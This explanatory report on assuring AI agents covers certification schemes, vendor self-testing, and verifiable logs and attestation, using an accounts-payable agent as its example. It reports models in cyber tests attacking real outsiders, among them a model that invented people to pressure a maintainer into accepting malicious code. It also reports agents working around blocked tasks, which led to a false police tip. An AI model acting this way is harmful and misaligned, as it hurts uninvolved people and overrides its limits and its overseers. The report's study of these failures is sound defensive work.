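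Poor evidence is a subtler problem, because it is hard to document why an attack failed. When a device rejects a password over an encrypted connection, the evaluator's recording shows the refusal but not the reason. Similarly, if a tester sends an agent 1,000 hostile invoices and it makes no bad payments, the account check may have blocked them, or the agent may have failed to read the attachments. In the second case, an attacker could succeed by sending a file the agent can read. A useful test report would therefore identify which control stopped each attack.

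A certificate applies only to the configuration that the laboratory tested. Vendors often describe that configuration in a separate supplement to the manual, and Patel says administrators can run a certified product for years without knowing the supplement exists. A buyer of the accounts-payable agent might follow the ordinary set-up guide and never switch on the human approval step that was active during the test. Patel suggests that products should have a command that shows administrators whether the product is in the evaluated configuration.

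In evaluations based on protection profiles, the laboratory searches public sources for known flaws and tests whether they apply to the product. It assumes an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge, but someone trying to steal from a company's payment system may be much more capable. Buyers probably misunderstand this search for vulnerabilities more than any other part of the evaluation, and may picture skilled attackers spending weeks on the product.

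More demanding evaluations miss things too. Patel names three serious flaws that researchers found in products certified at high assurance levels:

- ROCA allowed attackers to work out some private keys from the matching public keys.
- TPM-Fail exposed keys held in computers' security chips through tiny differences in how long operations took.
- Minerva used similar timing differences to recover keys from smartcards and cryptographic software.

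ROCA is the most awkward for defenders of certification, because the evaluations of the affected chips had claimed resistance to highly capable attackers.

Patel's list is limited evidence. It draws partly on one person's work at one laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and it doesn't estimate how often each failure happens. Seven of the nine classes of failure come from decisions that vendors could make differently, so much of the list supports preparing better rather than abandoning certification.

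AI agents also create a problem that better preparation won't solve. Common Criteria works best when a claim is a list the evaluator can check in full, such as the twelve encryption options a product supports. Nobody can list every email that might mislead an AI model. Patel treats both what to claim about such components and how to check it as open problems.

### When a certificate attracts the wrong vendors

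A certificate that is easy to get is most useful to vendors whom buyers would otherwise distrust. Economists call the result *adverse selection*, meaning that the applicants are worse than average and the certifier rejects too few of them.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested for this among websites. The certification company TRUSTe sold privacy seals for websites to display. Edelman compared its membership list with safety ratings for about half a million popular sites from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he served on. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address in each web form and counted the messages sent to that address. It also used virtual computers to install the programs it found and scan them for spyware.

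Edelman made the same comparison for a stricter seal from BBBOnLine, which came from the Better Business Bureau:

| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. About 0.17% of trustworthy sites held TRUSTe's seal, compared with about 0.38% of untrustworthy sites. A visitor who knew this would have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

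The association remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms. Weak enforcement probably contributed to it. TRUSTe charged members up to $7,999 a year, relied mainly on members' self-assessments, and had revoked only two certifications in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything.

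TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor wasn't an authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. It added that two of the four sites Edelman had singled out were no longer in its programme. The first objection is partly fair, since a site could send people hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. But harsh ratings alone wouldn't explain the gap unless SiteAdvisor rated sites with seals more harshly than others. And visitors who took the seal as a general sign of good conduct were still misled.

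The study shows that adverse selection can happen, not that it affects every scheme. AIUC-1 should be less vulnerable to it than TRUSTe was, if its attack tests are hard to pass. A STAR for AI entry based on the vendor's own answers has less protection against it.

### The allegations against Delve

A dispute in 2026 raised the more basic question of whether auditors always do the work their reports describe. Delve, a startup once valued at $300 million, sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and meet other compliance requirements. An anonymous author accused the company of producing fake compliance reports. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) describes the accuser as a former client. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* lists further allegations, including identical audit reports, fabricated evidence and the use of unaccredited overseas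 firms.

SOC 2 Type II reports are supposed to cover how controls worked over a period of months. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes an allegation that audit conclusions existed before the observation periods had ended.

Delve denies the allegations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, that similar wording comes from standard templates, and that its pre-filled documents are only starting points for customers. In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Kaushik blamed a cyberattack and a smear campaign. He also wrote that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". The company offered customers free repeat audits and said it was removing audit firms that didn't meet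 its standards.

These are allegations, not findings by a court or regulator, so they don't prove that the reports were fake. But by Delve's own account, customers receive a draft report to edit before the auditors test the controls. The company later stopped any automation that interacted with audit work. A buyer would have had trouble telling from a finished report how much the auditor had tested independently. The finance director could ask the audit firm which tests it ran, on what dates and with what samples.

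### What defenders of certification can reply

Smartcards may be the best example in certification's favour. In the most demanding evaluations, laboratories try to break the chip itself, assuming that attackers have considerable skill and equipment. In the chip-and-PIN case, Drimer and colleagues read the PIN from the wire outside the card's chip rather than extracting it from the chip. The attack on the IBM 4758 also avoided the hardware that evaluators had examined closely. One would expect this if hostile evaluation strengthens the parts it covers. But card makers might have built strong chips without it, and ROCA shows that these evaluations can miss a disastrous flaw.

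Defenders can also point out that a flaw in a certified product doesn't show that certification had no effect. Suppose 10 of every 100 certified products have a serious flaw, compared with 30 of every 100 similar products without certificates. Certification might then be preventing many flaws, but sceptics could still write a paper about the 10 failures. Outsiders also don't see some of the benefit. If an evaluator finds that a product supports only nine of the twelve encryption options its vendor claims, the vendor has to correct the product or the claim before getting a certificate.

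Famous failures therefore can't settle the argument. In a better test, the same outside testers would attack certified and uncertified accounts-payable agents without knowing which were which. They would use the same attacks, tools and number of attempts on each agent, then compare the attack success rates.

Even a large difference could be misleading, because careful vendors might be more likely to apply for certification. Researchers could separate the effect of certification from the quality of the applicants by offering free certification to a random half of a group of willing vendors and testing both halves afterwards.

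The study would need to be fairly large. Edelman found three untrustworthy sites among the 287 with BBBOnLine certification. The rate for uncertified sites would have predicted only about seven, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. If 20% of uncertified agents failed a standard attack test and certification halved that figure, researchers would need roughly 200 agents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Measuring each agent's attack success rate, instead of just recording a pass or fail, could reduce the number of agents needed.

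AIUC could run a simpler study with the agents it already tests. It could attack each agent when the vendor applies, then again after the repairs, using new attacks of similar difficulty. This would show how much agents improve between application and certification, though not whether certified agents are safer than uncertified ones.

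## The case for developers testing their own agents

A vendor's engineers have to fix the flaws an assessor finds in their agent, and they could often have found them sooner. If the agent handles accounts payable, for example, they know which instructions it receives, which checks run before a payment, and which parts of the code they wrote in a hurry. An outside assessor has to learn this first or test the agent without knowing it.

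The engineers can also test more often. If the vendor releases a new version every week, AIUC-1's quarterly tests would cover 4 of the year's 52 releases. The vendor can test every release against its whole collection of hostile invoices and hold back any release that fails. Waiting for an outside test each time would delay releases, including those that fix security holes.

Small vendors may not be able to afford much outside testing, least of all a Common Criteria evaluation. They may also have to share their source code and their customers' invoices with outside testers, any of whom could leak them.

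Nor is it obvious what a small firm gets for its money. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts what the field most needs. The group ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh in importance, and specifications for top-tier attack testing second in cost-effectiveness. People rarely ask for standards that already work well. (Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such tests, and they disclose that it could profit from the recommendations.)

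Supporters of self-testing also argue that an agent's failures hurt its vendor. If the agent sends money to a fraudster, the vendor could lose that customer and others who hear about it. This is the weakest of their arguments, because the buyer loses the money first, and an agent with internet access can harm people who never bought it.

Finally, an outside test can itself do damage. The assessor has to run the agent somewhere, often with its normal protections switched off, and may set up the test incorrectly. This happened in Britain in July 2026.

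### The AI Security Institute's July test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests the most capable AI models. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that AISI staff ran 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, inside a simulated network. To measure the most the agents could do, AISI gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Nobody told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe the task had no solution within its limits.

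In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among AISI's 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and the tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

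AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But AISI had no monitoring of the exercise itself, and it admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

A supporter of self-testing can fairly say that AISI exposed a stranger to an attack to learn about someone else's product. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that "you just don't test without monitoring" (*AI agents went rogue again*). Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, agreed that the experiment should have been monitored, but defended it as good science and thought AISI was right to disclose the incident.

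A developer that tested the same model with the same internet access would have put the same maintainer at risk, so AISI's mistakes don't show that outside testing is more dangerous than testing by developers. The test also revealed something important about the model, which AISI and Anthropic then investigated separately.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI researchers took the progress summary that Mythos 5 would have been working from just before it submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then let the model continue in a simulation. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack every time, although when asked directly it usually said the attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section telling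 it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts.

The researchers then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of attempts, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and at most 8% for Anthropic's other models. AISI could compare rival companies' products because it had access to every model's full reasoning and could switch off the filters. OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to give each other that access, so self-testing couldn't easily have produced this comparison.

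*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic published its own analysis the same day, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and called the behaviour severe. The two bodies agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved, or the newer models may have recognised that they were in a test.

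Outsiders have trouble determining what caused an agent's behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues suspected that training had rewarded finishing the task too heavily, but lacked the information about training to check. Anthropic could examine its training records and run new experiments, and it had already found that extra alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Anthropic therefore had better evidence about the cause, but also more reason to prefer the flattering explanation.

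### What Anthropic had in its own files

Anthropic didn't need AISI to learn that Mythos 5 would attack outsiders. It already had a record of the model doing so.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own past tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 runs and, by 24 July, had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. In one, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.

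The behaviour at AISI began the next day. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July, by which time AISI had stopped its test. A faster public warning might have spared the maintainer, though it would have left Anthropic very little time to confirm its findings.

The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions. If the company had kept quiet, probably nobody outside it would have connected the intrusions with its tests.

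These incidents seem to support the worry about outside assessors, because Irregular, the testing company, supplied the environment. Both companies thought it was sealed off from the internet, and Anthropic told the models so in its prompt, but the connection was open. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies and acknowledged that either could have checked. Anthropic also ran these tests as part of its own release preparations, so they would probably count as first-party under ISO/IEC's vocabulary, and the developer's control over the testing didn't prevent the mistake.

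The review also shows how much self-testing can miss. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic said that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Its July search, which a competitor's disclosure had prompted, also overlooked a fourth intrusion, from January. Staff found it in August while gathering files for a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

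Anthropic then widened the search in a way that hardly any outsider could. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged. It found no further incident as serious as the first four.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' values or judgement, partly because Claude had repeatedly written that the targets were simulated. By September, Anthropic had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards whatever would let it finish the task, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on what the model said it believed. The first account was more comfortable for Anthropic, and it was the only public one for about six weeks.

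Still, the company's own test produced less favorable results than AISI's. In the company's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in roughly 30% of attempts. In AISI's 100 scenarios, the same models tried to deliver malicious code 1% and 0.3% of the time, respectively. The tests used different scenarios and counted different actions, so the results don't contradict each other.

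### The false tip in Philadelphia

The July incidents all came from exercises in which somebody had asked a model to hack something. In September, Anthropic thought such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use. In October, it reported milder misbehaviour in more ordinary work.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of case. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and evaded the limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House, and judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

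According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report (2026), the cases described in detail arose during tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis and form-filling. In most of them, Claude couldn't finish a task as instructed and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. The accounts-payable agent could do the same without any attacker. For example, if an invoice doesn't match its purchase order, the agent might edit the order to match.

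One of the forms was a false tip about unsolved murders, which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to a Philadelphia police website in July (Fortune, 2026, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*; The Business Times, 2026, *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*). The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Comparing those two months with the three days AISI needed is a little unfair to Anthropic. AISI was looking at 122 runs, one of which set off a security alarm, while Anthropic had to find a single web form among an enormous number of routine actions. Still, the developer is supposed to have the advantage in exactly this situation, and Anthropic took two months to find and report what was in records it had from the start.

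The police had even less chance of working out what had happened, because they had the tip but nothing obvious to connect it with an AI company's testing. Similarly, the maintainer in AISI's test could see that somebody was pushing malicious code, but didn't know it was a model in a government laboratory. In both cases, the outsiders depended on the tester to check its records and admit responsibility.

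Anthropic admitted what had happened and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations while it checked its security and monitoring. That is better than most buyers could expect from an accounts-payable vendor with fewer staff and less public attention.

### Testing to improve and testing to convince

An engineer who tests an agent to improve it wants to find failures. Outside testers would struggle to match the developer at this, since the developer can test every build, read every log and trace a fault to its cause. Anthropic's searches were late and incomplete, but an outside body would have needed most of the company's data to carry them out.

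A vendor that tests its agent to win a customer would rather find no problems, and it can mislead the customer without lying. Suppose a weak agent has a one-in-five chance of passing any given test. A vendor that runs five separate tests has about a 67% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.8^5), and it can truthfully advertise that pass to a customer who can't see the other four results.

Fixing the faults a test finds can also make the test less useful as proof. When a hostile invoice tricks the accounts-payable agent, the vendor should fix the fault and add the invoice to its test collection. After a year of this, the agent may resist every invoice in the collection. That is an improvement, but a perfect score on those invoices is weak evidence that the agent will resist a new one.

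Buyers should give more weight to a vendor's admissions than to its clean results. Anthropic had little to gain by making up a story about a false tip to the police, so its account of that failure is easy to believe. When a developer reports no failures, its product may be safe, or the developer may not have looked for failures or may have decided not to disclose them.

Developers sometimes lack the records they need to investigate their own failures. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another failure that Anthropic disclosed in one of its own risk reports. For eleven months, filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons didn't run on traffic from about 50,000 contractors. The setting that disabled blocking also disabled logging, so Anthropic lost part of the evidence of what the contractors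 had asked for. Outsiders had no obvious way to discover the failure.

Developers can make their own tests more convincing by letting outsiders check them. When Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models would act against people's intentions, they released METR's review alongside it. Anthropic has also published the transcript of the Mythos 5 package incident, so anyone can dispute the company's interpretation. With modest effort, an accounts-payable vendor could do something similar. Before testing a release, it could send the buyer a plan that sets the attacks, the number of attempts and the pass mark, then report every result afterwards, including the failures.

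The finance director can also ask what the vendor's own tests found in the past year, how long each fault had been in the product, and who noticed it first. A vendor that releases weekly and has found no faults in a year probably hasn't tested thoroughly.

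## The case for logs and attestations that outsiders can verify

A buyer who asks a vendor about its past faults has to trust the answer. Supporters of verifiable evidence want the product itself to produce records that buyers can check without trusting the vendor or an assessor the vendor pays. One proposal submitted to the IETF, the body that sets many of the internet's technical standards, calls for evidence that captures each action as it happens, exposes omissions, and can be verified by outsiders without the cooperation of the agent's operator.

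A log can cover every payment the agent makes for a particular customer, with that customer's settings, while an attack test covers one release and the attacks the testers tried.

### What the log has to hold

Suppose the accounts-payable agent, which the vendor runs on its own servers, sends $48,000 to a fraudster. The bank statement shows the amount, the date and the destination. To work out whether an attacker, an employee or a software fault caused the payment, an assessor needs more:

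| Field | Example | What the assessor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Agent 17, acting for the accounts manager | Which agent acted, and for whom |
| Authority | An approval for this account, up to $50,000 | Whether anyone had permitted the payment |
| Input | The email and the attached invoice | What the agent read beforehand |
| Tool call | "Queue payment", with the account, amount and invoice number | Exactly what the agent asked for |
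| Result | Accepted, with the bank's reference | Whether the payment went through |
| Version | The release, model, instructions, tool definitions and approval settings | Whether this was the configuration that somebody tested |

Each record also needs a time and a transaction number that other systems share, so that the assessor can match it with their records.

A draft standard from the IETF (2026) sets a lower minimum. It requires seven items, including the agent's identity, the person it acts for, the tool, the requested action and whether the system allowed it. But *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that the list omits the details that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. A log could therefore record "queue payment: allowed" without the account number and still meet the minimum. It could also leave out the model version and the email that prompted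 the payment.

An agent needs its own credentials for logs to record its identity properly. If it shares a mailbox login with a clerk, the email provider's log can't show which of them sent a message. Under the IETF draft, the digital token that gives an agent access names the agent and, separately, the person it is acting for. Agents may also hand work to other agents. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that each agent add itself to the chain of delegation without removing anyone before it.

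Authority is harder to record. An agent might ask "Pay this invoice?" in a chat window and log the user's click as approval. Under the IETF draft, that click isn't authorization by itself, and the agent must tie it to a permission from an authorization server, a separate system that decides what the agent may do. Ideally, the permission names the account and the amount, so that an attacker can't get approval for one payment and substitute another. The permission still won't show what the approver understood. For example, an accounts manager may have approved a fraudster's account because the invoice looked genuine.

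### How an outsider can detect a deleted payment

Suppose the agent writes eight records on Monday, and record 5 describes the $48,000 payment. The vendor realises that its agent paid a fraudulent invoice and deletes the record. An ordinary log is a file or database table that administrators can edit, so an assessor would find seven records and no sign of an eighth.

A *hash chain* makes the deletion harder to hide. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, typically 32 bytes long. Any change to the data produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design that keeps an agent's permission checks on a separate machine, each record contains a sequence number, the previous record's hash and its own hash, which is computed from the other two and the record's contents. If the vendor deletes record 5, anyone who recomputes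 the chain will find that the previous hash stored in record 6 doesn't match the hash of record 4, which now comes before it.

However, the vendor controls the whole database, so it can renumber the last three records, recompute their hashes and produce a chain that verifies. An outsider can detect this only by comparing the new chain with a hash saved before the deletion.

The outsider must also recompute the whole chain to check one payment, which is slow for a log with millions of records. A *Merkle tree* avoids this by combining the hashes in pairs. Writing H for the hash function, the eight records give:

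- one hash for each record, a1 to a8
- four hashes for pairs of records: b1 = H(a1, a2), b2 = H(a3, a4), b3 = H(a5, a6) and b4 = H(a7, a8)
- two hashes for groups of four: c1 = H(b1, b2) and c2 = H(b3, b4)
- one *root* for the whole log: R = H(c1, c2)

On Monday evening, the vendor sends R to an outside witness. To prove later that record 5 was in the log, the vendor supplies the record and the hashes a6, b4 and c1. The assessor computes a5 from the record, then b3, c2 and R, and compares the result with the witness's copy. This is an *inclusion proof*. Each extra hash doubles the number of records the proof can handle, so a log of a million records needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The assessor doesn't have to see any other customer's invoices.

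If the vendor deletes record 5 on Tuesday, it can no longer produce this proof. But the assessor might not know there was a payment to ask about. A *consistency proof* solves this by showing that the new log contains all of the old one, unchanged and in the same order.

The agent writes four more records on Tuesday. If the log is intact, it has 12 records and the first eight form the same tree as before, so the new root is H(R, d), where d is the combined hash of records 9 to 12. The vendor sends d, and the assessor checks that H(R, d) equals Tuesday's root. Other log sizes need a few more hashes. If record 5 has been deleted, the log has only 11 records, and its first eight are now records 1 to 4 and 6 to 9. Their combined hash isn't R, and the vendor can't find any d for which H(R, d) equals Tuesday's root, so the check fails even though the assessor has never seen record 5.

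The choice of witness matters because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes, even a tamper-evident log can leave outsiders trusting the operator if the operator controls it. Like *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), the paper proposes recording hashes on a blockchain, but it accepts that timestamping services and public logs could do a similar job. Web browsers already rely on public Merkle-tree logs of website security certificates. For the accounts-payable agent, the buyer could be the witness by saving the root that the vendor emails each evening. If several buyers share a log, they should compare roots, because the vendor could otherwise show each of them a different history.

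The agent can also digitally sign each tool call with a secret key tied to its identity. The payment service checks the signature and keeps the signed request. The vendor then can't plausibly deny that its agent requested the payment, and the payment service can't invent a request. But if the vendor holds the key, it can still sign a false record.

### When the record is false from the start

Hashes protect a record only after it is written. If the agent's software leaves out a payment, the hash tree will preserve a log without that payment.

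In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the *harness* of coding agents, the software that carries out a model's tool calls and usually writes the log too. They added a hash chain to a harness called aider and made aider write false records. In 14 runs it omitted a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

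Harnesses also leave things out of their logs by accident. SWE-agent, a popular harness that the researchers ran unmodified, rejects any model reply that contains several tool calls at once. It recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejections for this or one other reason left gaps in the logs of 19 of 28 runs. The rejected calls didn't run, so the gaps may have been harmless, but a reader of the log couldn't have known about them.

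Even careful reading misses many altered records. In one study, researchers changed 115 records in one place each and asked AI models and people to spot the changes. The best model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%, respectively.

A second record, written outside the harness, worked much better. The researchers logged every message between the harness and the model, every process the agent started and every file it changed. Scripts then looked for anything that appeared in only one of the two records. They caught all 28 false records. In a trial with comparison rules fixed in advance, they caught 64 of 66 alterations. They raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, but they found that SWE-agent had left calls out of 15 of them.

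Another trial caught 109 of 115 alterations, but its original rules wrongly flagged 37 of 115 clean records. The researchers reduced that to one by adding exceptions after seeing the records, so the trial with fixed rules is better evidence. Even that trial used coding tasks of seven minutes or less, in a sandbox whose operator the researchers mostly assumed to be honest. That assumption matters because a vendor that writes both records can falsify both.

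Bank statements already provide an independent record of payments. The finance director's staff can check that every payment on the statement appears in the agent's log, and vice versa. The email provider's records can serve the same purpose for messages. Kuehlewind and Birkholz would have every outside service record the request it received rather than rely on the agent's description.

A vendor can't prove that its agent logged every action that leaves no outside trace. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves this by comparing two possible histories of March. In one, the agent makes only approved changes to supplier records. In the other, it also makes an unapproved change and doesn't log it. If the agent's log is the only record, it is identical in both histories, so no method of reading it can tell them apart. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because they are identical too.

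Disproving a claim is easier than proving it. One payment to an unapproved account on the bank statement refutes the claim that an agent "cannot pay an unapproved account", if the log of approvals is complete. If the approvals for that day are missing, the paper recommends a verdict of "undecidable" instead of assuming fraud or good conduct.

### Grading the evidence

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade records from 0 to 3 by the kinds of tampering that an outsider could detect. (They grade the assessor's independence separately, on two other scales.)

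| Can an outsider detect it if... | Grade 0: the agent's own account | Grade 1: logs the provider controls | Grade 2: signed records with witnessed roots | Grade 3: records made in attested hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the agent alters its record? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| the operator or host alters the log? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| the provider rewrites the log later? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
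| the provider invents records from the start? | No | No | No | Yes |
| someone compromises the hardware? | No | No | No | No |

An audit gets the grade of the weakest record its conclusion depends on. The vendor's ordinary log is grade 1. Signing its records and sending Monday's root to a witness would raise it to grade 2.

Whether a buyer needs grade 3 depends on how much it distrusts the vendor. Ghanem and Al-Bander modeled an audit numerically, using assumed values instead of data from real agents. Grade 3 audits detected no more of their first four faults than grade 2 audits did. When they added a fifth fault, invented records, every audit below grade 3 missed it. This result follows directly from how they defined the grades, but it illustrates that the most expensive evidence is worthwhile only against a vendor willing to lie from the start.

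The scale has no obvious place for a bank statement, which the vendor can't alter and which needs no special hardware. Grade 3 also wouldn't have revealed SWE-agent's missing calls, because the hardware would have correctly confirmed that the released version was running.

### Integrity is not coverage

A record can be authentic and still describe only part of what happened. Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate this with figures from Certisyn, a company that sells verification infrastructure and monitors 3,413 public web addresses. Certisyn had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have saved only part of the page. In 74 of these, the saved copy stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most Certisyn's software would read. Each copy had a correct hash even though it was incomplete.

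The company also found 298 pages whose contents had changed between visits. In 294 of them, the length in bytes stayed the same, so a check that compared only lengths would have missed nearly every change.

These figures come from web pages and one company's account of its own system, so they don't show how often agent logs have such problems. But an accounts-payable log could have them. If the log saves only the first part of a long attachment, it may leave out instructions hidden on page 60. And replacing one eight-digit account number with another doesn't change an invoice's length, so comparing lengths wouldn't reveal the change.

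Ghanem and Al-Bander propose attaching a statement of scope to each important record. The statement specifies whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the record excludes and why. For the accounts-payable agent, it might specify that the log covers every payment queued in March, omits the test account and stores only part of any attachment over 8 MB. If a record has no such statement, the assessor shouldn't draw conclusions about anything beyond the record's contents.

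### Remote attestation

Even a complete log leaves the buyer wondering which software produced it. The vendor can write "release 4.2" in every record while running something else. Remote attestation lets an outsider check this:

1. The vendor loads the software into an *enclave*, an isolated part of a computer whose memory even the machine's administrators shouldn't be able to read.
2. The hardware computes hashes of the software and firmware, called measurements.
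3. The enclave creates a new pair of keys, one secret and one public. The hardware signs the measurements and the public key with another key that never leaves the chip.
4. The outsider verifies the hardware's signature and compares the measurements with the published values for the expected software.
5. If both checks pass, the outsider can attribute anything signed with the enclave's secret key to that software.

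Attestation could make certificates more useful. A certificate for the accounts-payable agent could list the measurements of the release that the assessor tested, and the buyer could check that the same release handles its invoices. The measurements would have to cover the settings as well as the code, or the vendor could switch off the approval step without changing the measurements. If the agent sends its prompts to a model on another company's servers, that company would need to provide an attestation too.

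*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a working system for testing AI models this way. It is designed for the common case where the developer won't reveal its model and the auditor won't reveal its test questions, in case the developer trains the model on them. Each side encrypts its material and sends it to an enclave, which runs the test and publishes a signed result. The signature binds the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. Later, a user can send a prompt to the model in an enclave and receive proof that the answer came from the audited model.

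The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers compressed to fit the available memory. They sent it 500 prompts for each of three standard tests. It scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
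|---|---|---|
| Enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary processor with the same number of cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| GPU, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 |

Running the computation in the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as running it on an ordinary processor, and about 48 times as much as running it on the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the ordinary processor with the GPU, so it excludes the enclave's cost. At these speeds, an answer of 500 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) would take about four and a half minutes in the enclave and 2.5 seconds on the GPU.

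Most of this overhead came from running the model without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in support for enclaves could reduce it to about fivefold. The accounts-payable vendor could also leave the model outside and put only the approved-account check and the log writer in an enclave. Those are small programs, so the overhead would probably be modest. The buyer could then verify the check that blocks bad payments, but not which model had proposed them.

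### Hardware attacks, privacy and cost

Researchers have found several ways to attack this kind of hardware. Some attacks infer secrets from physical side effects such as timing, some interfere with the enclave, and some exploit how computers map memory addresses. Many require control of the machine or physical access to it, which the vendor or its cloud provider is more likely to have than a fraudster who sends emails. This is a problem because the buyer is trying to avoid having to trust the vendor.

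Verifiers can refuse measurements from affected versions only after a flaw becomes public. The buyer also has to trust the hardware's maker, which in the prototype was Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several makers' hardware, so that readers can choose which maker to trust. But this creates more places where the model and test questions could leak, since breaking any one enclave would expose them.

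Detailed logs create a privacy problem as well. The accounts-payable log would contain names, bank details and copies of invoices, and data protection law may require the vendor to delete some of them. Deleting a record would break the chain. The *aiAuthZ* design instead encrypts the sensitive contents and computes the chain from hashes of them. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted contents and adds a record of the erasure. An auditor can still verify the chain and see that the agent made a decision and what the outcome was, but can't recover the contents.

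Hashing short pieces of data needs care. There are only 100 million possible eight-digit account numbers, so a computer could hash them all within seconds and find the match. The vendor should mix a random secret into each hash and delete the secret along with the contents. It should also collect only the data it needs. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend keeping tamper-evident records only for facts that an audit will depend on.

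Overhead is a weak objection to tamper-evident logs, though a stronger one to running models in enclaves. Hashing a payment record takes negligible computing. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, the second record used 2.78 times as much storage as the logs it checked, but would have needed only 1.08 times as much without repeated copies of files. The software was about 230 lines long, plus 15 to 26 lines for each log format. The larger burden is probably staff time, because somebody has to investigate the discrepancies.

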